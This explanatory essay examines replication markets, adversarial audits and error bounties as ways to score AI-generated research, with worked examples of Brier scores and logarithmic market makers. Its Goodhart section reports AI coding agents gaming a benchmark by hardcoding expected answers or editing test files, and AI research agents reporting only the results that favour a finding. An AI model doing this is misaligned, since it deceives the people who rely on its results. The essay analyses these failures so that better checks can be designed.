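# Replication markets, audits and error bounties as checks on AI-generated research

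## What has to be checked in AI-generated research, and what counts as gaming the check?

AI-generated research is research in which an AI agent (a language model that can run programs and search the web as well as write) did most of the design, experiments, analysis and writing. Three mechanisms for checking human science might also work for scoring it. A replication market is a prediction market whose contracts pay according to the result of a later replication, so the price works as a forecast. An adversarial audit is an examination of research by someone assigned or paid to find its faults. An error bounty is a payment for each confirmed error or refutation. Most of the evidence on forecasting replication comes from papers written by humans, largely in the social sciences, and may not apply to AI-generated papers.

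### From question to paper

*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes one such agent, the AI Scientist. The user names a subfield of machine learning. The agent builds an archive of research directions, each with a title, a rationale and an experimental plan, then searches an index of published papers and discards ideas too close to existing work. Next it writes code and runs the experiments. In its more autonomous mode, it does this through a tree search: it tries many versions of the code and starts each stage from the best-performing version of the previous one. It keeps notes in the style of a lab journal and uses the notes and plots to fill in a blank conference template section by section, looking up citations over 20 rounds. Finally, a separate program, the Automated Reviewer, generates five reviews of the paper and combines them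 in a sixth pass into a decision to accept or reject.

The team sent three of the resulting manuscripts, with the organisers' consent, to a workshop at a major machine-learning conference in 2025. One scored above the average acceptance threshold. (The workshop accepted 70 percent of submissions, and the team had picked the most promising outputs at each stage, though nobody edited them.)

Yamada and colleagues also list common failures: naive ideas, code that does not implement the idea it is supposed to test, mistakes in running the experiment, and inaccurate citations. A reader can catch a naive idea or an inaccurate citation from the finished paper, but needs the working record to catch code that tests the wrong thing. This record includes the code, logs, data and intermediate outputs the agent leaves behind.

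### Why checking is the scarce step

Papers now take much less time to produce. Contaldi (2026), a physicist at Imperial College London, had an agent retrieve data, run a statistical analysis, draw the figures and write a first draft in about 3.75 hours, with about 60 interactions from him. He estimates that the conventional route would have taken at least a working week. His paper was about the rapid growth in the number of papers. Gault (2026) reported for the news site 404 Media that arXiv, the main preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science, received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Contaldi finds a break in the growth rate between December 2025 and February 2026, just after the release of models that can work alone for long stretches. In mathematics, submissions doubled within a year.

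Contaldi's method uses only counts and metadata, so it cannot identify which papers an AI wrote, and an unrelated change in the more formal fields could produce a similar pattern. Either way, more papers mean more work for whoever reads them. arXiv's moderators are volunteers, and since October 2026 the server has limited each submitter to two new papers a month. arXiv blames a small proportion of authors for much of the strain. But in mathematics, Contaldi found that about two-thirds of the growth came from an increase in the number of distinct authors, which a two-paper cap hardly affects. By 23 October the month's count was already 14 percent above the total for all of October 2025.

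Fabricated references give some idea of how much gets past existing checks. They are about the easiest error in science to verify, because one only has to check whether the cited paper exists. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked up 111 million references from four large collections of papers and compared the share they could not find with the share before language models came into wide use. From the excess, they estimate that there were 146,932 invented citations in 2025. An estimated 78.8 percent of the non-existent citations in manuscripts sent to arXiv passed moderation, which was not designed to audit reference lists. When the team followed 2,241 biology preprints into journals, 85.3 percent of the invented references remained after peer review.

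A second audit, by Maxim Topaz and colleagues in *The Lancet*, also found that fabricated references are becoming more common, but it counted far fewer of them. As *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarises it, one biomedical paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. The total was 4,046 fabricated references in a little over three years, whereas Zhao and colleagues estimate about twice that number in the same biomedical archive for August 2025 alone. Some of the gap probably comes from method, since the *Lancet* team left out references without a PubMed identifier and, as Practical Neurology notes, never estimated how many fabrications it missed. The upward trend is therefore well supported, but the number of fabrications remains uncertain. Both audits cover the general literature rather than AI-generated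 research specifically, and much of the problem there is presumably people pasting in chatbot output.

If such errors survive moderation and peer review, there is little reason to expect these checks to catch a subtle bug in an agent's analysis code. Readers are scarce, and so are the resources for testing hypotheses. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, argue that as the cost of generating a hypothesis falls towards zero, the bottleneck moves to laboratories, materials and patients, which do not get cheaper.

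### Three ways for a result to hold up

Suppose an AI agent gets the records of 4,000 appointments at one clinic, half of them preceded by a text-message reminder. It reports that patients kept 80 percent of the appointments with a reminder and 74 percent of those without, and concludes that reminders raise attendance by six percentage points.

- **Reproducibility**: the same analysis of the same data gives the same result. Somebody runs the agent's code on the same 4,000 records and sees whether six points come out.
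- **Robustness**: other reasonable analyses of the same data give a similar result. Somebody leaves out cancelled appointments, or adjusts for the patients' age. If the six points shrink to one, the finding hung on a choice that the agent happened to make.
- **Replicability**: the same question put to new data gives a similar result. Somebody sends reminders to patients at a different clinic and counts who turns up.

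A claim can easily pass one of these checks and fail another. If the agent's code counts cancelled appointments as kept, a rerun will reproduce the mistake exactly. If the agent ran no analysis and made up the six points, but reminders really do work about that well, the claim will fail to reproduce but will replicate. The Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that studies the reliability of research, reports that the three measures were only modestly correlated across the human-written social and behavioural papers in SCORE, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA.

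The choice of mechanism depends on what needs to be checked. A replication market pays only on whether a finding replicates, so an invented number will pass if the hypothesis is true. An auditor with the working record can catch the invented number but still not know whether reminders work at another clinic.

### Putting a number on belief, and grading the number

A confidence score is a number from 0 to 1 stating how likely a claim is to replicate. Once the replications are done, the Brier score measures how accurate someone's confidence scores were. It is the mean squared gap between forecast and outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the claim replicated and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 on the reminder claim scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the claim replicates and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if it fails. Answering 0.5 to everything always scores 0.25, so a forecaster who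 cannot score below 0.25 has contributed nothing. The Center for Open Science, which runs a contest in forecasting replications, wants automated methods to score consistently below 0.20 before it treats them as a workable answer to the shortage of evaluation.

The squaring is there for a reason. If a claim's true chance of replicating is p and the forecaster states f, the expected cost is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p).

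The term p(1 − p) is uncertainty that no forecaster can remove. The term (f − p)² is zero only when the forecaster states the true chance. If p is 0.8, the average penalty is 0.16 for an honest forecast of 0.8, about 0.18 for an inflated forecast of 0.95, and 0.20 for a hedged forecast of 0.6. A checker therefore gets its best expected Brier score by reporting what it believes, provided that it has no other incentive and cannot influence the replication.

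A good score depends on calibration and resolution. Forecasts are calibrated if about a fifth of the claims given a 0.2 chance of replicating do replicate, about four-fifths of those given 0.8, and so on. Resolution is how much forecasts rise and fall with the outcomes. If half of all claims replicate, a forecaster who always answers 0.5 has perfect calibration but no resolution, so the forecasts don't help anyone decide which paper to trust.

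### Goodhart's law, and three routes to an undeserved score

The Brier score grades the forecaster, but the producer of a claim wants the claim to get a high confidence score. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) describes Goodhart's law as the principle that a measure can stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. If producers know how a check works and gain by passing it, they will optimise for passing it, and the check will become less informative about whether their claims are true. Human scientists were already doing this with statistical significance long before research was automated.

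AI agents can be trained directly on the measure used to judge their work. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) acknowledges that good research is hard to capture in a well-defined reward, but names two convenient ways to score it with a single number: use an existing benchmark, or have a language model judge the work. The Automated Reviewer in The AI Scientist is an example of such a judge. On papers from 2025, its balanced accuracy in predicting a conference's decisions was 66 percent, the same as for human reviewers in an earlier consistency experiment. But it accepted 52 percent of the papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17 percent for the humans. Yamada and colleagues used its scores to compare versions of their system. An agent trained to maximize those scores would have a lot of room to raise them without doing better research.

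Gaming means raising a claim's score without making the claim more likely to be true, whether or not anyone intends it. This can happen in at least three quite different ways.

In deliberate deception, the familiar case, the producer knows that the claim lacks support and presents it so that the checker will believe it. People who run paper mills do this. It is harder to establish whether an agent does, because that requires evidence of what the agent had worked out, such as a log that records a failed experiment when the paper reports a success.

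Learned exploitation requires no such knowledge, because training strengthens whatever behaviour raised the score, including behaviour that exploits flaws in the scoring. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly et al., 2026) reviews cases from programming, including the EvilGenie benchmark, on which both OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code explicitly gamed the tests. Agents could game that benchmark by writing the expected answers directly into the program or by editing the test files. The research equivalent would be an agent that has learned to report whichever evaluation the judge tends to like.

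Selection can also produce a false finding, even if the agent doesn't lie and hasn't learned to game the check. Suppose reminders do nothing, and the agent tests 20 unrelated outcomes (attendance, punctuality, rebooking and so on), each with a 5 percent chance of looking significant by luck. The chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. If the agent writes up only that one, the paper's conclusion is false even though every number in it is accurate. A tree search that keeps the best-performing branch routinely does something similar, and so does a person who runs an agent 50 times and submits the best-looking paper.

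*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) draws a similar lesson from research on Goodhart's law, that the gap between score and quality grows with the pressure on the score and is a property of the measure, whatever the optimiser intends. It is therefore seldom possible to tell from a defect alone what caused it. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had an AI judge examine 135 AI-written follow-up papers, of which 114 failed on integrity, but that count does not show which failures came from lying and which from bad habits. The *Lancet* team had the same difficulty with fabricated references, which could have come from paper mills, intentional misconduct or careless use of AI. The cause matters because the remedies differ. Penalties may deter a deceiver, but dealing with selection requires a record of how many attempts the producer made.

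### Producer, checker, resolver

All three mechanisms involve the same three roles. The producer, usually an AI agent and the people who run it, makes the claim. A checker is a trader who forecasts whether the claim will hold up, an auditor who examines it or a bounty hunter who tries to refute it. The resolver is the person, laboratory or agent whose finding settles whether the claim held up. In the reminder example, the resolver is whoever runs the trial at the new clinic.

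An AI can hold any of these positions, and to some extent already does. The AI Scientist is a producer. AI also works as a checker, and Contaldi cites an estimate that it fully generated 21 percent of the reviews at a major machine-learning conference in late 2025. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* presents a resolver called Faraday, an agent trained to replicate research.

Each role can also fail while the other two stay honest. The producer can tailor a paper to what the checkers are known to favor. A checker can have a stake in the answer or be paid to ignore errors. The resolver can reach the wrong result even when everyone acts in good faith. Suppose the team at the second clinic saves time by reusing the agent's code, which counts cancelled appointments as kept. The new data may well appear to confirm the old, and the traders who bet on replication will be paid.

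## How does a replication market turn bets into a score?

Replication markets grew out of a proposal that scientists should bet on the questions they dispute. The economist Robin Hanson thought of this proposal, which he called "idea futures", in the autumn of 1988 and set it out in *Could Gambling Save Science* (1990). He notes in *Idea Futures* (1996) that others had published similar ideas before him.

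### What Hanson thought betting would fix

Hanson complained that academics do well mainly by telling a good story rather than by being right. Publications, grants and tenure depend on what other insiders think of a claim today, and a reviewer who approves a bad paper takes no personal risk. A bet has a set date for finding out who was right, and whoever was wrong loses money.

His mechanism starts with a pair of coupons. A bank sells "$10 if it rains on Monday" and "$10 if it does not" together for $10. Exactly one of them will pay, so the bank takes no risk. The buyer keeps one coupon and sells the other. If the rain coupon sells for $3.20, the price implies a 32 percent chance of rain. Coupons on a scientific claim work the same way, except that a panel of judges who agree to rule on the claim later takes the place of the weather report.

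Hanson thought idea futures would help people with unpopular ideas. The meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed continental drift in 1915, and other scientists dismissed it until long after his death. With idea futures, Wegener could have offered to bet at odds that implied a 20 percent chance that his theory would be proved right. His opponents would have had to accept that estimate or bet money to push it down.

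The market could also pay for research. In another of Hanson's scenarios, a foundation subsidises betting on the mass of the neutrino, and a laboratory spends about $300,000 measuring it. The laboratory keeps the result secret while it buys bets at the old price. It then publishes, sells at the new price and makes $400,000. A trader in a replication market could do the same on a smaller scale by rerunning an AI agent's code, finding a bug and betting against the claim before telling anyone.

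Hanson's judges were supposed to rule on the scientific question itself, perhaps a century later in Wegener's case. Traders in a replication market bet on a narrower question that can be answered sooner. Liu, Gordon and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Markets*, describe the contracts they used in SCORE, DARPA's programme on human-written social and behavioural papers. Each contract paid out if a replication with new data, and probably a much larger sample, found a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original.

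The price of such a contract is the chance of passing one test, which is not quite the chance that the claim is true. Suppose a real effect passes 90 percent of the time and a non-existent one passes 2.5 percent of the time. A price of 0.80 then corresponds to a probability of about 0.89 that the effect is real, and a contract on an effect known to be real should trade at 0.90.

### One contract, from opening to payout

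For example, a sponsor might open a market on the claim that text-message reminders raise attendance at a clinic. The market has two kinds of share, one that pays $1 if the claim replicates and one that pays $1 if it does not.

In an ordinary market each buyer needs a seller, and there may be nobody else interested in a particular paper. Chen and Pennock (2012), in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*, explain that few traders join such a market because few others are there. Those who do join have a reason not to post offers, since an offer reveals what they know and will probably gain them nothing. The usual solution is an automated market maker, a program that will always buy or sell at a price it calculates from the shares already sold. Even one trader who has read the paper can then move the price. The sponsor covers the program's losses.

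The most common version is Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule. Let q₁ be the number of "will replicate" shares that traders hold, q₂ the number of "will not replicate" shares, and b a constant that the sponsor chooses. The program keeps track of a cost function,

C = b ln(e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b)),

and charges each trader the difference between C after the trade and C before it. The price of a "will replicate" share is the rate at which C rises as q₁ rises:

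p = e^(q₁/b) / (e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b)).

The other price is 1 − p, so the two always add up to $1. When trading closes, p is the claim's confidence score.

In this example, b = 100 and all amounts are in dollars. At the start nobody holds any shares, so p = 0.5 and C = 100 ln 2 = 69.3. A trader reads the paper, decides that the claim has a 0.8 chance of replicating, and buys until the price reaches 0.8. This happens when e^(q₁/100) = 4, which takes 138.6 shares. C is then 100 ln 5 = 160.9, so the trader pays 160.9 − 69.3 = $91.6. If the claim replicates, the shares pay $138.6 and the trader gains $47.0; otherwise the trader loses the $91.6. At a 0.8 chance of replication, the trader expects to make 0.8 × 47.0 − 0.2 × 91.6 = $19.3.

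Would it pay to stop earlier, or to exaggerate? The table gives the result of three choices for a trader who believes 0.8.

| Price after the trade | Shares bought | Cost | Gain if it replicates | Loss if it fails | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 84.7 | $51.1 | $33.6 | $51.1 | $16.7 |
| 0.8 | 138.6 | $91.6 | $47.0 | $91.6 | $19.3 |
| 0.9 | 219.7 | $160.9 | $58.8 | $160.9 | $14.8 |

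A trader's expected profit is highest when the price matches their belief, for the same reason that a forecaster gets the best expected Brier score by reporting the true chance. *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) notes that the trader in effect faces a scoring rule. The profit is b times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the actual outcome's new probability to its old one. Here that is 100 ln(0.8/0.5) = 47.0 if the claim replicates and 100 ln(0.2/0.5) = −91.6 if it does not.

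The market's score differs from the Brier score in two ways. Its logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, while the Brier penalty for a single forecast can't exceed 1. For example, a trader who pushes the price from 0.5 to 0.99 and turns out to be wrong loses $391. Traders are also scored against the previous price, so anyone who agrees with the market earns nothing.

A second trader then thinks the claim has a 0.6 chance of replicating and buys 98.1 "will not replicate" shares for $28.8, which lowers the price of the first contract to 0.6. This trader gains $69.3 if the claim fails to replicate and loses the $28.8 if it replicates.

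### What the sponsor pays

If the claim replicates, the two traders together gain 47.0 − 28.8 = $18.2, which the sponsor pays. If it fails, they lose 91.6 − 69.3 = $22.3, which the sponsor keeps. A single trader would have gained or lost the same amounts by moving the price straight from 0.5 to 0.6. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, explains that each new trader takes over the previous trader's position, so the payments in the middle cancel out. The sponsor's cost therefore depends on the first and last prices, however many people trade in between.

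The sponsor loses the most if traders push the price all the way to the correct answer. That loss is 100 ln(1/0.5) = 100 ln 2, or $69.3. In general, the sponsor of a two-outcome market that opens at 0.5 can lose at most b ln 2.

The average cost is lower. *LOPMM* (2026), which designs a market maker for combined bets, gives the sponsor's average loss if the closing price is the true probability. For a market that moves from 0.5 to 0.8, the sponsor pays an average of $19.3 for the information, exactly what the first trader expected to earn.

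The choice of b therefore determines how much information the sponsor can buy. With b = 10, moving the price to 0.8 costs $9.16 and brings an expected profit of $1.93, which is too little to get many people to read a paper. A larger b raises the expected profit, but traders then need more money to move the price. With b = 100, a trader with $25 can move the price only from 0.5 to about 0.61.

This is a practical problem when people and programs trade together, because the closing price depends partly on how much money each trader has. Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, ran 12-hour markets with this rule on human-written social-science papers. They gave each person $25 per market and each trading program $500, so that no program would run out of money. They then tuned the liquidity with those amounts fixed, so that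 neither group would dominate the other. Each program represented one paper from a training set of 402 past replications and bought shares in papers with similar features; none of the programs was a language model.

### When almost no claim is replicated

No sponsor can afford to replicate every claim in the market, as we have assumed so far. SCORE aimed to give confidence scores to about 3,000 papers, with only about 100 replications using newly collected data and 150 using existing data that the original papers had not used. For AI-generated research, the share of claims replicated could easily be much smaller, since papers are getting cheaper to produce without any matching fall in the cost of clinical trials.

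If the sponsor replicates 1 percent of claims, chosen at random, and refunds all bets on the others, the trader who expected to make $19.3 now expects to make $0.19. The best price to report is still 0.8, but the trader has almost no reason to spend hours reading the paper carefully to find that out. An AI trader that can read a paper for ten cents would still make a profit, but the sponsor would get only about as much reading as ten cents buys.

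Scores can become less reliable if traders can guess which claims the sponsor will pick for replication. Liu and colleagues point out that traders may then concentrate on those claims and neglect the rest. The scores would look good on the replicated claims and be much worse on the others, and nobody would notice, because only the replicated claims can be checked.

The standard remedy is to divide the payouts by the probability of selection. If each claim has a 1 percent chance of selection, the sponsor multiplies gains and losses on the selected claims by 100. The trader then has a 0.8 percent chance of gaining $4,700, a 0.2 percent chance of losing $9,163, and a 99 percent chance of getting the stake back. The expected profit is 0.008 × 4,700 − 0.002 × 9,163 = $19.3, as before.

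In theory, this restores the whole incentive. But the trader has to set aside $9,163, possibly for a year or more while the replication runs, to earn $19.3 on average. The standard deviation of the result rises from about $55 to about $587. The calculation also assumes that traders are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about the average, and few people are close to risk-neutral about that much money.

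Hanson's 1990 essay had already proposed an "audit lottery" that avoids the large deposit. In his example, a market holds $10, judges may take at most 10 percent of the money as their fee, and the judge charges $5. The market therefore gambles its $10 for a chance at $50. If it wins, it can pay the judge, and every bet is worth more. If it loses, every bet becomes worthless and no one judges the claim. For the reminder claim, the trader would pay $91.6 at the start and never owe more. The trader would have a 0.8 percent chance of receiving $13,863 and would otherwise lose the $91.6. The average profit is still $19.3, but I doubt many graduate students would take that deal either.

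The sponsor is better placed to bear the risk. With scaled payouts, one selected claim can cost up to $6,931. But a sponsor who draws exactly 30 claims out of 3,000 can lose at most about $208,000, the same maximum as if every claim were replicated at the original stakes. A trader with positions in hundreds of claims can spread risk in a similar way, but a specialist who knows a great deal about four papers can't, even though that knowledge would be particularly useful to the market.

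### Letting prices choose what to replicate

Picking replications at random seems wasteful if a sponsor can afford only a few. Liu and colleagues hope that confidence scores will eventually guide the choice, for instance towards claims with low scores. They also suggest that machine-learning conferences could use quick forecasts to prioritise spot checks. But once prices determine which bets get settled, traders have a reason to distort them.

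*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues) illustrates this with a manager who uses a market to choose between two software developers. The same thing can happen when a sponsor can pay to replicate only one of two claims. Suppose claim A trades at 0.6 and claim B at 0.5, and the sponsor will replicate whichever has the lower price when trading closes. The last trader believes A has a 0.8 chance of replicating and that B's price is about right.

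If this trader moves A to 0.8 and leaves B alone, the sponsor replicates B and refunds the bets on A, so the trader earns nothing for knowing something useful. To avoid this, the trader also spends $120.4 pushing B up to 0.85. A now has the lower price, so the sponsor replicates A and refunds the $120.4. The trader expects to make about $9.15 on A, and B's published confidence score is 0.85, which nobody believes.

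This needs good timing, because if somebody else trades afterwards and pushes B back down, the sponsor will replicate B and the manipulator will probably lose money. But the flaw in the rule is that it let the manipulator in the example lie about B for free, since nobody was going to check B.

Random selection repairs this, if every claim has some chance of selection and the payouts are scaled accordingly. Let d be the probability that the sponsor replicates a claim, and let S be the trader's profit on that claim before scaling. The trader receives S/d with probability d, so the average is

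d × (S/d) = S.

The selection probability cancels out of a trader's expected score, so the trader gains nothing by trying to raise or lower it.

The sponsor can still favour doubtful claims. Suppose the lower-priced claim has a 90 percent chance of being selected for replication and the other has a 10 percent chance, with payouts multiplied by 1.11 and 10 respectively. The trader expects to gain $9.15 from correcting A's price, whichever claim has the lower price. Pushing B from 0.5 to 0.85 now loses an average of $33.7, because B may be selected too.

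Chen and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary as well as sufficient. If some action has no chance of selection, no scoring method can guarantee that truthful reporting is always a trader's best choice. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) adds that traders don't need to know the selection rule in advance, as long as they trust that every action has a chance of selection. A sponsor could therefore keep the exact rule private until trading closes.

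Sealed forecasts are an exception. In *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021), which is about lending, people report simultaneously without seeing each other's answers. Nobody then knows which option the combined reports will favour, and under some technical conditions this uncertainty replaces the lottery. In principle, a sponsor could run a sealed survey and replicate the claims with the lowest scores. But the survey would lack the main attraction of a market, which is that each trader sees the current price and corrects it.

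*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) objects that the lottery forces the decision maker to choose options that look inferior, and that making those choices rarer produces erratic rewards and large worst-case losses. Chen and colleagues admit that their manager is unlikely to hire the slower developer just to give bettors a reason to bet truthfully. I think this objection is weaker for replication. Replicating claims that everybody already trusts uses up replications, but it also shows whether claims priced at 0.9 hold up about nine times in ten, which a sponsor who replicated only doubtful claims would never learn.

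The proof also assumes that traders are risk-neutral, treat each trade as if it were their last, and have no outside interest in which option is chosen. A producer betting on its own paper may well have such an interest.

### Paying for forecasts without a replication

Even with perfect incentives, a trader may have to wait a year to be paid. Liu and colleagues worried that the wait would discourage people. Participation was already low, with 218 active traders making 1,729 trades on 300 claims in the first round, fewer than six per claim. The researchers wanted to pay something each month, before any replication had finished.

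Peer prediction methods score a forecaster by comparing the forecast with what other people report. If two people have each read the same paper carefully, their opinions should be correlated, so agreement is some evidence of effort. But the basic form is easy to abuse. If everyone else approves every claim without reading it, a forecaster may score best by doing the same. Liu and Chen (2018) note in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* that such untruthful patterns were more common in experiments than the truthful one. The score also measures agreement with the group rather than accuracy.

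Liu and Chen's surrogate scoring rules are designed for a sponsor who has an unreliable stand-in for the replication result but knows how often it is wrong. The rules aim to correct the scores for those errors.

Let e₀ be the probability that the stand-in reads "replicates" when the claim would fail, and e₁ the probability that it reads "fails" when the claim would replicate. Let S₁ be the Brier score that a forecast would earn if the claim replicated, and S₀ the score if it failed. The surrogate score is

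[(1 − e₀)S₁ − e₁S₀] / (1 − e₀ − e₁) when the stand-in reads "replicates", and

[(1 − e₁)S₀ − e₀S₁] / (1 − e₀ − e₁) when it reads "fails".

For a forecast of 0.8, S₁ = 0.04 and S₀ = 0.64. If e₀ = 0.3 and e₁ = 0.1, the surrogate score is −0.06 when the stand-in is "replicates" and 0.94 when it is "fails". An ordinary Brier score can't be negative, but the surrogate score equals the true Brier score on average. If the claim would replicate, the stand-in is right 90 percent of the time, and the average is 0.9 × (−0.06) + 0.1 × 0.94 = 0.04. If the claim would fail, the average is 0.3 × (−0.06) + 0.7 × 0.94 = 0.64. The score is noisy on any one claim, but the noise averages out over many claims, and forecasters again do best by reporting what they really believe.

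The correction also divides by 1 − e₀ − e₁, so it fails when the stand-in carries no information about whether a paper replicates. If the stand-in is "replicates" for every paper, for example, then e₀ = 1, e₁ = 0 and the denominator is zero.

Liu and Chen use the report of another, randomly chosen forecaster as the stand-in, and estimate the error rates from how often forecasters agree across many questions. Suppose three people judge each claim, all with the same error rates, and make their mistakes independently. The sponsor can count how often one, two or all three say "replicates". From those counts, the sponsor can work out both error rates and the share of claims that would replicate, but will get two mirror-image solutions, one with mostly good claims and the other with mostly bad claims and forecasters who get things backwards. To choose between them, the sponsor needs to know only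 whether most claims hold up or most fail.

Liu and colleagues used surrogate scoring in the Replication Markets project. Each monthly round began with a week of individual surveys, followed by two weeks of open trading. The team divided the survey questions into 30 batches, calculated surrogate scores for each batch and gave prizes to the top forecasters. Participation rose after the prizes began. The weighted survey answers correlated strongly with the market prices, but the team said that without replication results it couldn't say much about whether it had found the real experts.

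Prizes for the top few also weaken the incentive to be truthful. Although the surrogate score rewards accuracy on average, a forecaster who is behind may have a better chance of winning a prize by exaggerating their forecasts and hoping to get lucky.

The method depends heavily on the assumption that forecasters' errors are independent once the true answer is fixed. Under this assumption, knowing that one forecaster wrongly trusts a bad paper doesn't help the sponsor predict whether another will. This is already doubtful for human scientists who trained in the same departments and admire the same journals, and it is even less plausible for several copies of one language model.

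Suppose three copies of a model judge every claim, always agree, and are right 70 percent of the time. The sponsor concludes from their agreement that they never make mistakes. A human expert gives a 0.1 chance to a claim that all three copies have wrongly approved. The sponsor therefore gives the expert a score of 0.81, close to the worst possible, and the copies a perfect 0.

Knowing the true error rates doesn't solve this. Suppose the sponsor has run enough real replications to learn that the copies are wrong 30 percent of the time in each direction, and so sets e₀ = e₁ = 0.3. If one copy is the forecaster and another is the stand-in, they always match, and the forecaster scores −0.75 on every claim. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who was right about everything would average 0, so the copy scores better than a perfect forecaster despite being wrong on 30 percent of claims. To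 score it properly, the sponsor needs a stand-in that makes different mistakes.

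## How accurately have people and machines forecast replication?

Testing forecasters' accuracy takes real replications, although a market can run for a few months on a stand-in. Researchers have compared forecasts with replication results since 2015. They have tested markets, discussion groups, statistical models and language models, always on human-written papers and nearly always in the social and behavioural sciences.

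### The early markets

Anna Dreber and colleagues published the first test of replication markets in 2015, using psychology studies that a large project was then replicating. Three similar tests followed, on laboratory experiments in economics, on social-science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, and on a psychology project called Many Labs 2. Michael Gordon and colleagues pooled the results of all four in 2021. If a closing price above 0.5 counts as a forecast that a study will replicate, the markets were correct for 73 percent of the studies. The traders' average answers to a survey taken before the markets opened were correct for 66 percent.

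Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) summarise those results and add a new test in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*. Students at the University of Hong Kong were replicating 28 classic experiments on social psychology and decision-making. The team gave each trader $50 and ran markets in December 2019 and September 2020, with 37 to 56 traders on each claim. The average closing price was 0.70, but only 16 of the 28 claims (57 percent) replicated. The correlation between price and outcome was 0.43 (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.69), compared with 0.58 in the pooled data. The prices correctly predicted 18 outcomes, two more than a forecast that every claim would replicate.

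Traders were too optimistic in both sets of markets, by 14 percentage points in the pooled data and by 13 in the new test. This error is fairly easy to correct. The Brier score equals the variance of the forecast errors plus the square of the average error, so a uniform excess of 0.13 adds 0.13², or about 0.017. The new markets had a Brier score of 0.22, and subtracting 0.13 from every price would have lowered it to about 0.20. Subtracting 0.14, the excess in the earlier markets, would have worked almost as well. But a sponsor can make this correction only for a literature in which somebody has already measured the optimism.

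### What SCORE replicated

The early markets mostly covered well-known experiments, while SCORE covered a wider range of research. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), SCORE's researchers sampled claims from 3,900 papers published in 62 journals between 2009 and 2018, in fields from criminology to finance.

Andrew Tyner and 291 co-authors report the replications in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026). They tested 274 claims from 164 papers and got a statistically significant result in the original direction for 151, or 55.1 percent. Some papers contributed several claims, so they also calculated the rate with each paper counted once, which was 49.3 percent. In almost 10 percent of papers, the replication found a significant effect in the opposite direction.

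The team drew the papers at random but could replicate only those for which it had the resources and a willing researcher. Psychology therefore made up 24 percent of the sampled papers and 35 percent of the completed replications. All the claims were positive results, usually with a p-value below 0.05. (The p-value is the chance of getting a result at least as strong if there were no effect.)

The replication rate also depends on what counts as success. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 criteria, and the share of papers that passed ranged from 28.6 to 74.8 percent. One criterion required the original effect to fall inside the replication's confidence interval. Few papers met it because the effects were much smaller in the replications, where the median correlation was 0.10, compared with 0.25 in the original studies.

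This shrinkage limits how well anyone can forecast. The median replication had a 99.6 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. For a correlation of 0.25, this takes about 330 participants. But if the true correlation is 0.10, a study of that size will find a significant effect only about 44 percent of the time, so a forecaster who knew the effect was real should still bet slightly against the replication. This calculation combines medians from claims that vary a lot, so it only illustrates the problem. Still, some of the 45 percent of claims that failed were probably true, and a forecaster could not have predicted which true claims would fail by chance, however carefully they read the papers.

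### Groups that talk instead of trading

Two teams of people forecast the SCORE replications. Replication Markets used the surveys and markets described in the previous section. The repliCATS team, led by Fiona Fidler at the University of Melbourne, had small groups discuss each claim. *repliCATS-SCORE* describes the team's data on 4,000 claims.

The groups followed the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Each member reads the paper and privately estimates the chance that the claim will replicate. The members then see and discuss one another's estimates and reasons, but do not have to reach agreement. Afterwards each member privately gives a second estimate, and a formula combines the estimates into one confidence score.

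Suppose five people assess the claim about text-message reminders, and their first estimates are 0.8, 0.75, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, which average 0.61. The person who said 0.2 has noticed that the analysis counts cancelled appointments as kept. When this person explains the mistake in the discussion, the others lower their estimates to about 0.4, and the average falls to 0.36. In a market, the same person would do best to keep quiet, buy "will not replicate" shares and explain the mistake later, if at all.

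The discussion also leaves a written record of people's reasons, which a price does not. An editor can learn from a price of 0.36 only that people doubt the claim, but after reading about the cancelled appointments can ask for a new analysis. However, a confident speaker can talk a group out of a correct opinion. The private first estimates provide some protection, because they show what people thought before anyone spoke.

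*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* tested forecasts from Replication Markets and repliCATS against only 37 replications. Accuracy ranged from 68 to 76 percent for Replication Markets, with a median of 73, and from 59 to 78 percent for repliCATS, with a median of 68. The Center for Open Science's announcement lists repliCATS before Replication Markets and credits them with success rates of 76 and 78 percent "by best performing metric", so it seems to have the two figures the wrong way round.

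Of 37 claims, 76 percent is 28 and 78 percent is 29, so the two methods differ by one claim and it hardly matters which got which figure. The 95 percent confidence interval around either figure runs from about 60 percent to almost 90. The best figures are also somewhat inflated, because the repliCATS team had 38 formulas for combining estimates, and whichever does best on 37 claims probably leads partly by luck. All 38 use the same judgements, so the inflation is smaller than it would be with 38 independent attempts, but the medians are a safer guide to how either method would do on new claims.

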